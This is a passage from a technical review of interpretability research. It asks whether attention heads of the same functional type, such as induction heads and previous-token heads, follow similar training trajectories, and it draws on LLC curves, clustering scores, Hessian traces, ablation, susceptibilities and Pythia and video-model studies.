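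The silhouette compares a curve's average distance $a$ to the rest of its own group with its average distance $b$ to the nearest other group. Its value for that curve is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

and the overall score is the average over all curves. The Calinski–Harabasz index is

$$\frac{B/(k-1)}{W/(n-k)},$$

where $n$ is the number of curves and $B$ is the scatter between groups, meaning the total scatter minus $W$. For the Davies–Bouldin index, each group has a spread, which is the average distance of its curves from its centre. One adds the spreads of two groups, divides by the distance between their centres, takes the worst such ratio for each group, and averages over the groups. Higher is better for the first two scores, and lower is better for the third. For Euclidean k-means, they were:

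| Layer | Groups | Silhouette | Calinski–Harabasz | Davies–Bouldin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | **0.58** | 19.07 | 0.48 |
| First | 3 | 0.43 | 10.52 | 0.39 |
| First | 4 | 0.38 | **20.21** | 0.46 |
| First | 5 | 0.20 | 15.60 | **0.34** |
| Second | 2 | **0.57** | 13.97 | 0.47 |
| Second | 3 | 0.49 | 19.28 | 0.50 |
| Second | 4 | 0.49 | 22.82 | 0.47 |
| Second | 5 | 0.37 | **31.91** | **0.35** |

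In the first layer, the three scores are best with two, four and five groups, not with the three groups that match the types. In the second layer, the silhouette score is best with the two groups that match the types, but the other two scores are best with five.

Much of this disagreement comes from groups with only one head. Such a group has no spread, which improves the Davies–Bouldin index, but its silhouette is zero by convention, which lowers the average. Since the first layer has only one current-token head, even a perfect grouping must contain a group of one. Wang and colleagues didn't find the scores useful. They point to the small number of curves and suggest that scores based on Euclidean distance may not suit curves whose most important feature is shape.

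They therefore chose the number of groups by eye, settling on both three and four for the first layer and both two and four for the second. The first layer has three types of head and the second has two, and anyone who knew this would find it hard not to see the same number of families in the curves. The researchers were open about the choice, but the number of groups isn't independent evidence for the types.

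Including more heads would make the scores more reliable but wouldn't guarantee a clear answer. *Pruning as a Lens* (2026) grouped the heads of two image-recognition transformers by similarities in their attention, trying between two and ten groups. The groups were weakly separated and no number of groups was clearly best, so the paper treats them as tendencies rather than sharp categories. The same may be true of heads in language models, in which case there is no exact number of kinds of trajectory.

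### Scoring the agreement

An exact match is easy to recognise, but a partial match needs a score. The adjusted Rand index looks at every pair of heads and asks whether the two heads are together or apart. For $N$ pairs in all, let $P$ be the number of pairs with the same type, $Q$ the number in the same group, and $a$ the number for which both are true. If the heads were assigned at random, $a$ would be $PQ/N$ on average. The index is

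$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{a-PQ/N}{\tfrac12(P+Q)-PQ/N}.$$

The index equals 1 when two groupings match perfectly and averages 0 for random groups of the same sizes. Wang and colleagues don't report it, so the values below are new calculations from their published groups.

The appendix's description of the first layer makes a good worked example, even though it is probably mistaken. With three groups, it implies the current-token head alone, 0:0 with the two previous-token heads, and the other four multigram heads together. Eight heads form $N = 28$ pairs. The types contain $P = 10 + 1 = 11$ pairs, ten among the five multigram heads and one between the previous-token heads. The groups contain $Q = 3 + 6 = 9$ pairs. Seven pairs are together in both, six of them multigram pairs and the other the previous-token pair. Random assignment would give $11\times 9/28 = 3.54$, so

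$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{7-3.54}{10-3.54}=0.54.$$

The index is the same if 0:0 splits off instead of the current-token head. The groups in the figures give these values:

| Method | First layer, three groups | Second layer, two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean k-means | 1 | 1 |
| Shape-based k-means | 1 | 1 |
| Ward | 0.36 | 1 |
| Time-warping k-means | 0.36 | 0.16 |

The two low values for time warping have different interpretations. In the first layer, 0.36 is the highest index that groups of three, three and two heads could reach, because the types have sizes five, two and one. A random assignment would do as well only one time in 14. So the curves are related to the types even here, and the index is low because the group sizes don't match the type sizes. In the second layer, a random split into two groups of four would keep the induction heads together three times in seven, so the value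 of 0.16 is no evidence that this grouping picks out induction heads, though it may pick out heads that follow rules.

### Why random assignment is too easy to beat

If heads were assigned at random to groups of the same sizes, the chance of a perfect match with the types would be 1 in 28 in the second layer and 1 in 168 in the first. A better match than chance rules out little more than the possibility that the curves are unrelated to the types, since anything that sets the induction heads apart would be enough to produce one. For example, the induction heads might have low LLCs at the end of training, or matter more for code, and k-means could then separate them even if their histories were unremarkable.

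Even a perfect match in the second layer would occur 3.6% of the time under random assignment, just below the 5% threshold that many scientists use. No simple correction accounts for the freedom to choose the method and number of groups, because the methods agree too often to count as independent attempts. Combining the two layers gives a much smaller probability, but that figure depends on the first-layer match that k-means reached by getting stuck.

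### A stricter test

Studying more heads would be the most useful change. If four of a layer's 16 heads were induction heads, a random group of four would contain exactly those heads one time in 1,820. Four induction heads also form six pairs instead of one, which would give some idea of how much their curves normally vary. The layer would also need several heads of another specialised type, because otherwise the test would again show only that induction heads differ from everything else.

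The researchers would also have to fix the types, the distance and the number of groups before comparing groups with types. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) does some of this in a study of 17 models. It groups the 20 top-ranked heads of each model by the correlation between their attention profiles and stops merging groups at a distance of 0.5, so nobody has to pick the number of groups by eye. It then compares the largest groups with templates fixed beforehand and counts a correlation of at least 0.5 as a match. A cut-off of 0.5 is arbitrary, but using the same one for all 17 models makes it much harder to adjust to get a desired result.

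Subtracting the average curve from each head's curve does not change the groups that Euclidean k-means produces. A better way to remove the common trend would be to fit each head's curve as a multiple of the average curve plus a constant, and then group the heads by what is left over. It also helps to plot the trend. *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training* (2026) plots selected heads from nine training runs of video-generating models against the average and the middle 80% of all heads. In every run the selected heads rise above that 80% band while the average stays flat or falls, so a general trend can't explain their rise. Some of the contrast probably comes from the selection itself, because heads have to show a large enough effect to be included. The number selected also varied between runs of the same size. One run yielded 75 heads, many of them close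 to the cut-off, while others yielded smaller and more clearly separated sets.

The most important comparison is with groups based only on the trained network. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) clusters attention heads in two protein models without any training curves, using features of the trained networks such as how strongly a head attends to a fixed relative position. The three resulting groups closely match the types that the researchers had found by inspection. This isn't surprising, because the features are close to the definitions of the types, but it means that a match between clusters and types is not in itself evidence about how the heads develop.

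For LLC curves, the equivalent test would run the same algorithm on each head's final values on ordinary text and code, and measure how much the adjusted Rand index improves when the earlier checkpoints are included. Wang and colleagues thought the earlier checkpoints were needed. A second test could shuffle the type labels only among heads with similar final values. If the real labels still agreed with the groups better than the shuffled ones, the final values couldn't explain the difference.

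Even that would not show that the order of events matters, because Euclidean k-means ignores order. To test whether it matters, researchers could cluster the curves using time warping, then repeat this after shuffling the checkpoints in the same way for every head. If the shuffled curves produced groups that matched the types no worse, the types would differ in their LLC values during training, but there would be no evidence that they differ in how those values change from one checkpoint to the next.

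## Whether other training runs and other measures give the same groups

Wang and colleagues trained the two-layer network three more times from different seeds to find out whether the groups were specific to one training run. They also tracked the original run's heads with two other measures, the curvature of the loss and the effect of ablation.

### Three more runs

All four runs produced the same types of head, but not in the same numbers:

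| Run | Previous-token heads | Current-token head | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 |
| 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 |
| 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 |
| 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 |

The heads' positions are arbitrary, but the number of induction heads equals the number of previous-token heads in every run. This might be because induction heads depend on previous-token heads, but four runs are too few to tell. Wang and colleagues say only that the remaining heads "seem to be" multigram heads.

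Together, the runs contain six induction heads, which form 15 pairs instead of one. They also contain four current-token heads, enough to check whether current-token heads develop alike.

Wang and colleagues assigned each head in the new runs to one of the groups that shape-based k-means had found in run 1. This test is stricter than the original clustering because the groups were not fitted to the new heads.

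They report that the groups carry over to the new runs, but give two examples of exceptions, both in the first layer. When the heads in run 2 are divided into three groups, the run's only previous-token head is placed in the current-token group. In run 3, the current-token head doesn't separate from the other heads. The old groups therefore fail for at least two of the seven previous-token and current-token heads in the new runs.

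The results were better in the second layer, since neither exception concerns an induction head. If the old groups identified exactly the right heads there, luck is unlikely, because someone who knew only how many induction heads each new run had would guess them all correctly one time in 1,792.

The choice of method still matters, because Wang and colleagues note that shape-based k-means transfers to other seeds better than their other methods do. Shape-based distance ignores scale and uniform delays, so this suggests that, for heads of one type, the height or timing of the curves varies between runs more than their shape does.

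The LLC of the whole network is less consistent across runs. In some runs it never shows the fall that defines stage LM3, although Hoogland and colleagues found that fall with all five of their seeds, possibly because the sampler settings differed. The LLCs of the multigram heads start to fall after LM2 in every run, so some features of development are easier to see in single heads than in the whole network.

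### Curvature of the loss

The Hessian is the table of second derivatives of the loss, which describe how sharply the loss curves around the current weights. Its trace adds up the curvature along each weight. For one head with weights $v_1, \ldots, v_m$, it is

$$\mathrm{Tr}(H)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial v_i^2}.$$

Wang and colleagues estimated the trace by drawing random vectors $r$ whose entries are all 1 or −1 and averaging $r^{T}Hr$, whose expected value is the trace. They used 50 such vectors and 100 text samples. The results depended little on these numbers, whereas LLC estimates need careful tuning.

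They then compared the heads' curves by eye. In the first layer, the curves partly distinguish the types of head. The current-token head stands apart because of the size of its trace, and the multigram heads share a peak around the end of LM2 or LM3. The two previous-token heads stay on a plateau until the induction heads are reading most strongly from their output.

The second layer is more ambiguous. Induction head 1:7 peaks later than the other heads, but 1:6 could plausibly belong with the multigram heads. The curves are also unstable, so it is hard to tell whether a second peak in 1:6's curve is real. Computer code had helped to separate the induction heads' LLC curves, but the trace on code was too noisy to settle the grouping.

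Wang and colleagues tried two related measures, but only on the whole network, so the results can't show whether heads fall into groups. The first, the trace of the Fisher information matrix, is similar to the Hessian trace but uses text that the model itself generates. Its curve had much the same shape as the Hessian trace's but was noisier. The second, the Hessian's rank, is the number of directions in which the loss is curved. The researcher must choose how much curvature counts, and two ways of choosing gave different curves, neither of which showed the known stages clearly.

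### Ablation at every checkpoint

Wang and colleagues also ablated each head throughout training, replacing its output with zero, its average output, or its output on a different text (resampling).

The scores of both previous-token heads rise during LM4, when the induction heads that use their output are forming. The current-token head's score starts to rise late in LM2, peaks during LM4 and then falls. Head 1:7 shows a clear rise in LM4. Head 1:6 is harder to pick out, although its curve differs in shape from those of the multigram heads.

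The three kinds of ablation mostly give curves of the same shape, and resampling separates the types best. The main exception is the bracket head 1:3, whose curve peaks at the end of LM2 only when the head's output is set to zero. Setting it to zero removes the output's average value, which the other two methods preserve. The peak may therefore mean that later computations relied on that average rather than on anything the head did for a particular text.

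| | LLC curves | Hessian trace | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Group together | Similar plateaus | Both rise in LM4 |
| Current-token head | Separate | Separate in size | Rises, then falls |
| Induction head 1:7 | Groups with 1:6 | Later peak | Clear rise in LM4 |
| Induction head 1:6 | Groups with 1:7 | Resembles multigram heads | Less distinct |

Only the LLC clearly groups the two induction heads together. With the other measures, only one of them stands out. The similarity of their trajectories therefore depends partly on using the LLC, and a researcher who had started with the Hessian trace might have concluded that the two heads develop differently.

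Head 0:0, which attended to spaces early in training, shows the opposite pattern. Its ablation scores differ from those of the other multigram heads until LM5, but its LLC curve has a similar shape to theirs. Which measure works better therefore depends on the aim, since the LLC curve is a better guide to this head's final type and the ablation scores are a better guide to its earlier function.

### How independent the measures are

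Wang and colleagues argue that agreement between the Hessian trace and the LLC is meaningful because they are calculated so differently. The trace uses second derivatives at a single setting of the weights, while the LLC estimate uses gradients and losses at many nearby settings, so an error in one is unlikely to reappear in the other.

This is a good reason to think that the agreement isn't an artefact of the sampler. But two calculations can be free of shared errors and still measure nearly the same thing. By the earlier formula for a loss of $hw^2$, a direction with curvature $H = 2h$ adds about $0.075H$ to the LLC estimate at the study's settings, as long as $H$ is well below 1. In shallow directions, the LLC estimate is therefore almost a rescaled Hessian trace. In steep directions the contribution levels off at 1/2, while the trace keeps growing. Three invented heads show the difference:

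| | Curved directions | Curvature in each | Hessian trace | LLC estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.5 |
| Head B | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 30 |
| Head C | 10,000 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 74 |

All three have the same trace, but their LLC estimates differ greatly. A few steep directions can dominate the trace, which may also make it unstable. When the two measures agree about a group of heads, some of that agreement follows from how they are calculated. Their disagreement about head 1:6 is more informative, because it suggests that its resemblance to head 1:7 depends on how much weight the measure gives to steep directions.

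Ablation is less closely related to the LLC, since it changes a head's output rather than its weights. Even so, the final rankings of the heads by Hessian trace, LLC and resampling score are all similar. Heads that matter equally to the loss could therefore have similar scores on all three measures even if they have different functions.

### Susceptibilities

A measure that also accounts for what a head helps to predict would be a better check. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed such a measure, the susceptibility, in *Structural Inference*. It describes how a head's local loss responds to a slight change in the mix of text.

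Let $q$ be the training text and $q'$ some other text, such as computer code. A small shift towards $q'$ gives the mixture

$$q_h=(1-h)\,q+h\,q'.$$

The researcher samples settings of one component's weights, as for the weight-refined LLC. Let $\phi_C$ be the amount by which each setting raises the loss on the training text. The susceptibility is the rate at which the average of $\phi_C$ changes as $h$ increases from zero, divided by $n\beta$. Baker and colleagues show that it equals

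$$\chi_C=-\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi_C,\ L'-L\big),$$

where $L'$ is the loss on the new text and $L$ is the loss on the training text.

The minus sign arises because adding code to the mix steers the sampler away from weights that predict code badly. If those weights also predict ordinary text badly, the average of $\phi_C$ falls, so the susceptibility is negative.

The new "text" can even be a single token in a particular context. This invented example uses four draws of one head's weights:

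| | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in overall loss | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | |
| Loss on token A minus overall loss | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.025 |
| Loss on token B minus overall loss | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | +0.025 |

The draws that do the most damage overall are especially bad for token A, which suggests the head normally helps predict A. The same draws make token B easier to predict, so the head normally makes B harder to predict. Baker and colleagues call these two cases expression and suppression.

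Susceptibilities are not independent of the LLC, because a susceptibility is approximately proportional to the rate at which a head's refined LLC changes as the text shifts. Baker and colleagues also used the same kind of sampler, with nearly the same settings, on the same four networks. But when they compared susceptibilities with the effects of ablation on individual tokens, for two heads and two kinds of text, they found a negligible correlation, so susceptibilities evidently contain information that ablation scores don't.

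### Separating heads by their susceptibilities

Baker and colleagues measured every head's susceptibility to 20,000 tokens from each of several collections of text at the end of training. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of heads that account for most of the variation. Each head has a loading on each component, and heads with loadings of the same sign tend to respond to tokens in the same way.

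The first component is nearly uniform across heads and accounts for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. Some of this uniformity probably comes from the estimation method, because one of the averages Baker and colleagues use to calculate the covariance is the same for every head. They take that average from draws in which all the network's weights vary.

The second component is the important one for grouping heads. In the original run, it has positive loadings on the previous-token, current-token and induction heads and negative loadings on all the multigram heads. It accounts for only 1.8% of the variation in the first layer and 0.4% in the second, but for 39% and 45% of what remains after the first component. The same division appears in all four runs. Each layer could be divided in 127 ways, so a match in every run is very unlikely to be luck.

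This is stronger evidence for the induction circuit than for separate types of head, because the second component puts the current-token head on the same side as the previous-token heads. The third component is loosely related to bracket matching, with positive loadings on five heads, including all three bracket heads.

These results describe only the end of training, so they can confirm that the heads differ in function but not that they developed differently. An appendix examines development more directly by including 29 checkpoints. Each row of the data contains all sixteen heads' susceptibilities to one collection of text at one checkpoint, so heads with similar loadings have susceptibilities that change similarly over training across many kinds of text.

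The first component is again uniform. The second has negative loadings on the six multigram heads of the second layer but not on the two induction heads, which supports the second-layer groups that Wang and colleagues found. It doesn't support their first-layer groups. Only one of the two previous-token heads, 0:1, has a strong loading on the second component, and the third component groups the current-token head with the multigram head 0:0.

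The analysis is a limited test of trajectories for two reasons. Principal component analysis, like Euclidean k-means, ignores the order of the checkpoints. Also, 13 of the 29 checkpoints come from the first 2,000 steps, so the first 4% of training gets almost half the weight.

### Maps that group tokens

Other work with susceptibilities groups tokens rather than heads, based on how the heads respond to each token. *Embryology of a Language Model* describes each token in its context by sixteen susceptibilities, one for each head. It maps 260,000 tokens at several checkpoints of the two-layer model using UMAP, a method that tends to place tokens with similar susceptibilities close together in two or three dimensions.

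Tokens that complete a repeated sequence separate from other tokens between steps 9,000 and 17,500, as the induction heads form. Over that period, the share of these tokens' variation that lies along the second principal component rises from 2.3% to 6.4%. The map also has an unexpected fin at its side, made up of spaces that follow other spaces. These are roughly ordered by the number of spaces before them, which suggests that the network has learned to count spaces.

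The maps look very similar in all four runs, with the same kinds of token in the same regions. But the tokens in the fin separate from the main body partway through training only in runs 1 and 2.

A map of tokens can't show whether heads with the same function develop alike, even if the map is similar across training runs. If two heads swapped their susceptibilities for every token, the distances between tokens would stay the same, and so would the map. Swapping them at only one checkpoint would change both heads' trajectories without moving any point on the map. In this respect, the maps are closer to function trajectories than to component trajectories, because they show that the network has come to treat two kinds of token differently, regardless of which heads are responsible.

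The same paper also plots each head's average susceptibility to each kind of token over training. These curves are component trajectories, so they bear directly on the question. Their overall shapes are fairly consistent across the four runs, especially for induction patterns in the second layer, and the runs differ most after the heads' curves have spread apart. But the paper compares the curves by eye and doesn't test whether they sort the heads into types. A next step would be to run the clustering methods on them.

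Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, applied the token-based approach to Pythia-14M, a trained model with 14 million weights. They measured the susceptibilities of 780,000 tokens in context and linked each token to those with the most similar values. They found 510 clusters, which are sets of tokens with many links to each other and few to tokens outside the set. One cluster contains "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject. Asterisks used for multiplication fall into different clusters from those used to format text.

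To check whether the clusters were specific to one small model, Gordon and colleagues measured the same tokens in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights. The clusters remained much better separated than random ones. This is good evidence that models of different sizes learn to distinguish some of the same patterns, but it doesn't show how components develop during training, because the clusters contain tokens, not network components, and come from a trained model.

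### Single heads in larger models

No study appears to have sorted a larger language model's heads by their LLC curves and checked the groups against types found in another way. Some work comes close. *From Global to Local* estimated LLC curves for the heads of a four-layer network, but used them to compare samplers. Baker and colleagues mention that Wang and colleagues estimated similar quantities in Pythia-70M.

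Researchers have followed single heads in larger models with other measures. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) derives an approximation of attention weights early in training and compares it with the heads in layers 2, 13 and 24 of Pythia-1.4B. The heads in layer 13 diverge from one another sooner than those in the other two layers, and the heads in layer 2 are especially slow to resemble the approximation. Since the timing depends on the layer, a study of a larger model would have to distinguish differences between layers from differences between types of head. The paper doesn't label the heads by function, so its curves don't show whether heads of the same type develop along similar trajectories.

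Cost is one obstacle to a larger test. Baker and colleagues spent about $2,000 to estimate susceptibilities for all 384 heads of Pythia-410M at one checkpoint, and about $5,000 for the same number of heads in Pythia-1.4B. Covering 29 checkpoints, as they did for the small model, would cost about $58,000 for Pythia-410M and $145,000 for Pythia-1.4B. LLC curves should be cheaper because they don't require measuring the loss on many additional kinds of text. A study could also save money by measuring fewer heads, such as ten induction heads, ten previous-token heads and ten others from the same layers. That would still provide far more pairs of each type than the four small networks combined.

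## When heads of one type appear in larger models

Most of the evidence about larger models comes from simpler measurements than the LLC, mainly of where heads attend. Researchers have used these measurements to test whether heads of one type appear at about the same point in training, both across networks and within a single network.

### Previous-token attention in 36 training runs

Trott measured previous-token attention in 36 training runs of Pythia, with nine seeds for each of four model sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million weights). At each of 16 checkpoints, Trott fed the model sentences from ten English stories of about 1,000 words each, averaged each head's previous-token score over the sentences, and recorded the highest average in the network.

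The maximum rose sharply somewhere between steps 512 and 2,000. A single smooth curve that depends only on the training step accounts for 95% of the variation across all 36 runs. The choice of text made little difference. In the smallest model, the rise began around step 1,000 for every seed and every story.

The strongest head's location was less predictable. In Pythia-14M it was in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others, and across model sizes the strongest heads tended only weakly to be in the middle layers. Trott concludes that the timing of these heads is systematic but their location is not. The conclusion about location is less secure, because dividing each head's previous-token attention by its attention to the current token changed the results on location but not on timing.

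Larger models had a slightly earlier onset, a steeper rise and a higher peak. But taking the maximum across heads could produce part of this trend, because Pythia-14M has 24 heads and Pythia-410M has 384. Suppose each head has a 1% chance of attending strongly to the previous token by step 1,000. The smaller model would have at least one such head 21% of the time and the larger model 98% of the time, even though heads in the larger model develop no faster. Comparing equal numbers of randomly chosen heads would remove this advantage.

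The correlations of 0.99 within a size and 0.95 across sizes are also weaker evidence than they look, because they mostly reflect the shared rise and reveal little about the 140,000 steps after it. Twelve of the 16 checkpoints are at or before step 1,000, when the rise had barely begun, and the last three are at steps 50,000, 100,000 and 143,000. (The paper lists step 1,000 twice, so it is unclear when the remaining checkpoint falls.) Suppose two runs both stay at 0.1 for the first twelve checkpoints. Over the last four, one climbs from 0.5 to 0.8 in equal steps, while the other falls from 0.8 to 0.5 in the same way. Their correlation is 0.90, which is lower than the reported values but still high, even though the runs move in opposite directions after the onset.

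Trott also found that two runs correlated more strongly when both models were larger, which might fit the hypothesis that better models converge on similar solutions. To measure how distinct each size was, Trott divided its average distance from the other sizes by the spread among its own seeds. This ratio fell from 11.4 for Pythia-14M to 2.4 for Pythia-160M, which is consistent with convergence, but rose to 4.0 for Pythia-410M.

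The biggest limitation is that Trott's function trajectories track only the strongest head at each checkpoint, so heads that appear later don't show up unless they overtake it. If a network formed one previous-token head at step 1,000 and nine more at scattered times up to step 100,000, the maximum could jump once and then stay flat. An appendix plots the individual heads in layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-14M, and the strong heads in different seeds rise at roughly the same checkpoints. But Trott doesn't measure how similarly two previous-token heads in the same network develop, or compare them with heads of other types. The shared onset could therefore be a feature of previous-token heads or just of this period in Pythia's training.

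### Five ways for two heads to correspond

Trott's experiment supports a broader argument about what it means for two networks to contain the same component. Neuroscientists match cell types by their gene expression, function, timing and connections, and Trott proposes five similar axes of correspondence for networks:

| Axis | What two components have in common |
|---|---|
| Functional | They meet the same functional definition |
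| Positional | They are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth |
| Developmental | They emerge at similar points in training |
| Relational | They interact with other components in the same way |
| Configurational | They correspond to similar regions or structures in the space of weights |

Induction heads do well on the first four criteria. They fit the same functional definition in models of many sizes, tend to appear at similar relative depths, develop similarly during training, and work with previous-token heads.

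Trott thinks function is probably the only axis on which two components must match to count as the same, and notes that in evolution, too, different systems often achieve the same goal in different ways. But the other axes can still be informative. If two heads do the same job but emerge at different times, researchers can look for a cause, such as a difference in model size. Trott adds that a match on several axes should make us more confident that two components are the same.

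If researchers count similar development as evidence that two heads are the same, they will tend to reject pairs that developed differently, which biases any test of whether heads with the same function develop alike. To avoid this bias, they need to label the heads by function before looking at the trajectories. Trott's experiment doesn't fully meet this standard, because Trott identifies heads by their attention and leaves their effect on predictions to future work.

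### Circuits that form at similar token counts

An earlier study, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024), looked at heads with more specific functions. It traced circuits, the parts of a network that carry out particular tasks, in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. One of the four tasks was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Another was to give a plausible end year, later than 1732, for a war that began in 1732.

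At each of 154 checkpoints, the researchers searched for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when every other connection carried signals from a misleading version of the sentence. They then scored each head in the circuit for particular functions and added up the scores:

$$S(t)=\sum_{h\in C_t}s_h(t).$$

Here $C_t$ is the circuit at step $t$, and $s_h(t)$ is how strongly head $h$ performs the function.

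In most models, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens. Successor heads, which respond to "Thursday" by making "Friday" more likely, appeared at about the same time. Name-mover heads, which copy the correct name in the first task, emerged between 2 and 8 billion tokens. The models learned each task around the time its heads appeared or shortly afterwards.

Larger models did not always learn the name task sooner. Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights learned it fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned it at about the same rate as the 160-million-weight model. Tigges and colleagues suggest that a limit on how quickly the heads can form may explain this.

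The results are good evidence of a common schedule within Pythia, although the measurement is coarse. After step 1,000, the checkpoints are about 2 billion tokens apart, so the range from 2 to 8 billion tokens includes only four checkpoints. All the models also learned from the same text in batches of the same size. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one family of models and think the shared text may explain the shared schedule, because networks may first learn the skills that are useful most often.

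The schedule doesn't seem to hold for other model families. Xu's *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* counted previous-token heads and found that they became common much later in OLMo 1B than in Pythia 1B, although the two models are similar in size.

Adding up the scores also hides differences between heads. When Tigges and colleagues plotted individual heads in Pythia-160M, the main successor head was losing its function late in training just as another was gaining it. In this network, then, two heads of the same type had nearly opposite component trajectories, even though the function itself appeared at the expected time.

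### Heads that resolve word meaning

In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Pamela Rivière and Sean Trott studied how models handle ambiguous words. "Lamb" means meat in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". If a model distinguishes the two meanings, its vectors for "lamb" should differ more between these phrases than between two phrases where it means meat. They measured this difference for 504 pairs of sentences and compared it with people's ratings of how closely the meanings were related. They also measured how much each head attended from the ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning.

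By step 2,000, Pythia-14M had nearly reached its final level of agreement with the human ratings, although that level was low. The researchers repeated the analysis with nine seeds. In each, the head that ended up attending most to the informative word had its largest increases in attention between steps 1,000 and 2,000. That head was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the others. Like previous-token heads, heads of this type therefore start to develop at about the same time across seeds, but not always in the same position.

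The similarity may arise because some of the heads are the same. The informative word always came just before the ambiguous one, so an ordinary previous-token head would do well on this test. To separate the two functions, the researchers inserted extra words, as in "friendly sort of lamb". Two heads in layer 3 of the main Pythia-14M model attended to the informative word in the original sentences. With the extra words, one still attended to "friendly", but the other attended mainly to "of", as a previous-token head would.

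Ablating the head that still found "friendly" did more harm earlier in training, while ablating the other head did more harm later. Judged on the original sentences alone, the two would count as heads of one type that developed differently. The test with extra words suggests that they had different functions all along, which supports Wang and colleagues' claim that heads that compute differently develop differently. The researchers designed that test to find out how general each head's behaviour was, not to explain the difference in timing, so it is better evidence than a functional difference found by looking for an explanation afterwards.

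In Pythia-410M, several heads kept attending to the informative word even when the researchers moved it or changed its part of speech. Ablating six of them had only about a thirtieth of the effect of ablation in Pythia-14M, perhaps because other heads do overlapping work. The heads' trajectories are poor evidence that heads of one type develop alike. The researchers chose these heads partly for how closely their attention tracked the model's performance during training, so their attention would rise at similar times whatever their function.

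The onsets of several functions in Pythia overlap:

| What the heads do | Pythia models | Onset, in billions of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attend to the previous token | 14M to 410M | 1–4 |
| Perform induction | 70M to 2.8B | Soon after 2 |
| Copy the correct name | 70M to 2.8B | 2–8 |
| Attend to the word that settles a meaning | 14M | 2–4 |

A head that starts to specialise at 3 billion tokens could be any type in the table, so we can't identify its type from its onset alone.

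### Positional and symbolic heads

Artificial tasks make it easier to control what heads have to do. In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-layer transformer with one head per layer on two puzzles. Each puzzle had 480,000 sequences of 17 tokens, some set aside for testing.

In the number puzzle, the last token is a number, and the model has to look back that many places. If it finds another number there, it hops back again, until it reaches a letter, which is the answer. In the letter puzzle, each token is a pair of characters, and the model hops from the last pair to the earlier pair that starts with the last pair's second letter. Both puzzles take one to four hops.

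The researchers classify heads by swapping earlier tokens. After a swap, a positional head keeps attending to the same places, while a symbolic head follows the tokens to their new places. Each head gets a score for each behaviour and counts as pure if one score is high and the other is low. The researchers also prove that a purely symbolic head can't perform the look-up in the number puzzle and that a purely positional head can't perform the one in the letter puzzle. The two types therefore differ in what they can compute, regardless of their training trajectories.

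In the number puzzle, positional heads became pure one after another. The model learned to solve one-hop sequences first, then those with two, three and four hops, because longer sequences need more positional heads. Symbolic heads, which pass the answer up through the later layers, formed early enough to support each step. In the letter puzzle, the model learned all four lengths at nearly the same time, because they all depended on a symbolic head in the last layer, the last required head to form.

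Heads of the same type did not all begin to form at the same time here. The positional heads all perform the same kind of look-up, but a head that handles the fourth hop is probably of little use until other heads can handle the first three. The timing of symbolic heads also varied. They formed early in one puzzle, but the last of them formed late in the other. This may be partly because their function differs between the puzzles. In the number puzzle they only pass information along, while in the letter puzzle they also perform look-ups.

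Because the design has a single head per layer, any two heads of the same type are in different layers, so we can't tell how much of the scatter comes from depth. Repeating the experiment with several heads per layer would show whether heads of one type in the same layer emerge together.

### Temporal heads in video models

A study of video generators provides many more heads to compare. *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training* follows every temporal head in nine training runs of Open-Sora, an open video model, at sizes from 306 million to 1.03 billion weights. Temporal heads move information between the 16 frames of a clip. The researchers measured how concentrated each head's attention was:

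$$\text{concentration}=1-\frac{H(p)}{\log 16},\qquad H(p)=-\sum_{i=1}^{16}p_i\log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of attention that goes to frame $i$, and the score is an average over many such distributions. Attending equally to all 16 frames gives 0, attending equally to four gives 0.5, and attending to only one gives 1.

The selected heads were those whose concentration rose by more than 0.1 and whose curve passed a test for a change in slope. They made up between 3.6% and 12.8% of the heads in each of the four main runs. In the two main runs of the 760-million-parameter model, their onsets ranged from about step 2,000 to beyond step 60,000.

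Concentration doesn't show which frames a head attends to, so the researchers also inspected the final attention maps of 34 selected heads from these two runs. Twenty attended mainly to their own frame, much as a current-token head attends to its own position. Thirteen attended mainly to the frame just before or after, and one remained diffuse. The paper doesn't give separate onset ranges for these patterns, but heads kept joining the selected group throughout training, so two shared onsets, one for each main pattern, could hardly explain the scatter.

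Heads also differed in how their attention changed during training. One head's attention to its own frame rose from 7% at step 7,000 to 76% at step 50,000 and then hardly changed. Another head's attention to the previous frame grew steadily from 27% near the start of training to 51% near the end. These are only two heads, and their final patterns differ, so they don't show how much heads with the same pattern vary.

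The locations of selected heads were more consistent across seeds than their timing. The first temporal block contained selected heads in every run, and the two main 760-million-parameter runs had five selected heads in the same positions, compared with 0.8 expected by chance. All five were in the first block, but within that block the overlap was no greater than chance. One head that mainly attended to the next frame in one run attended to the previous frame in the other.

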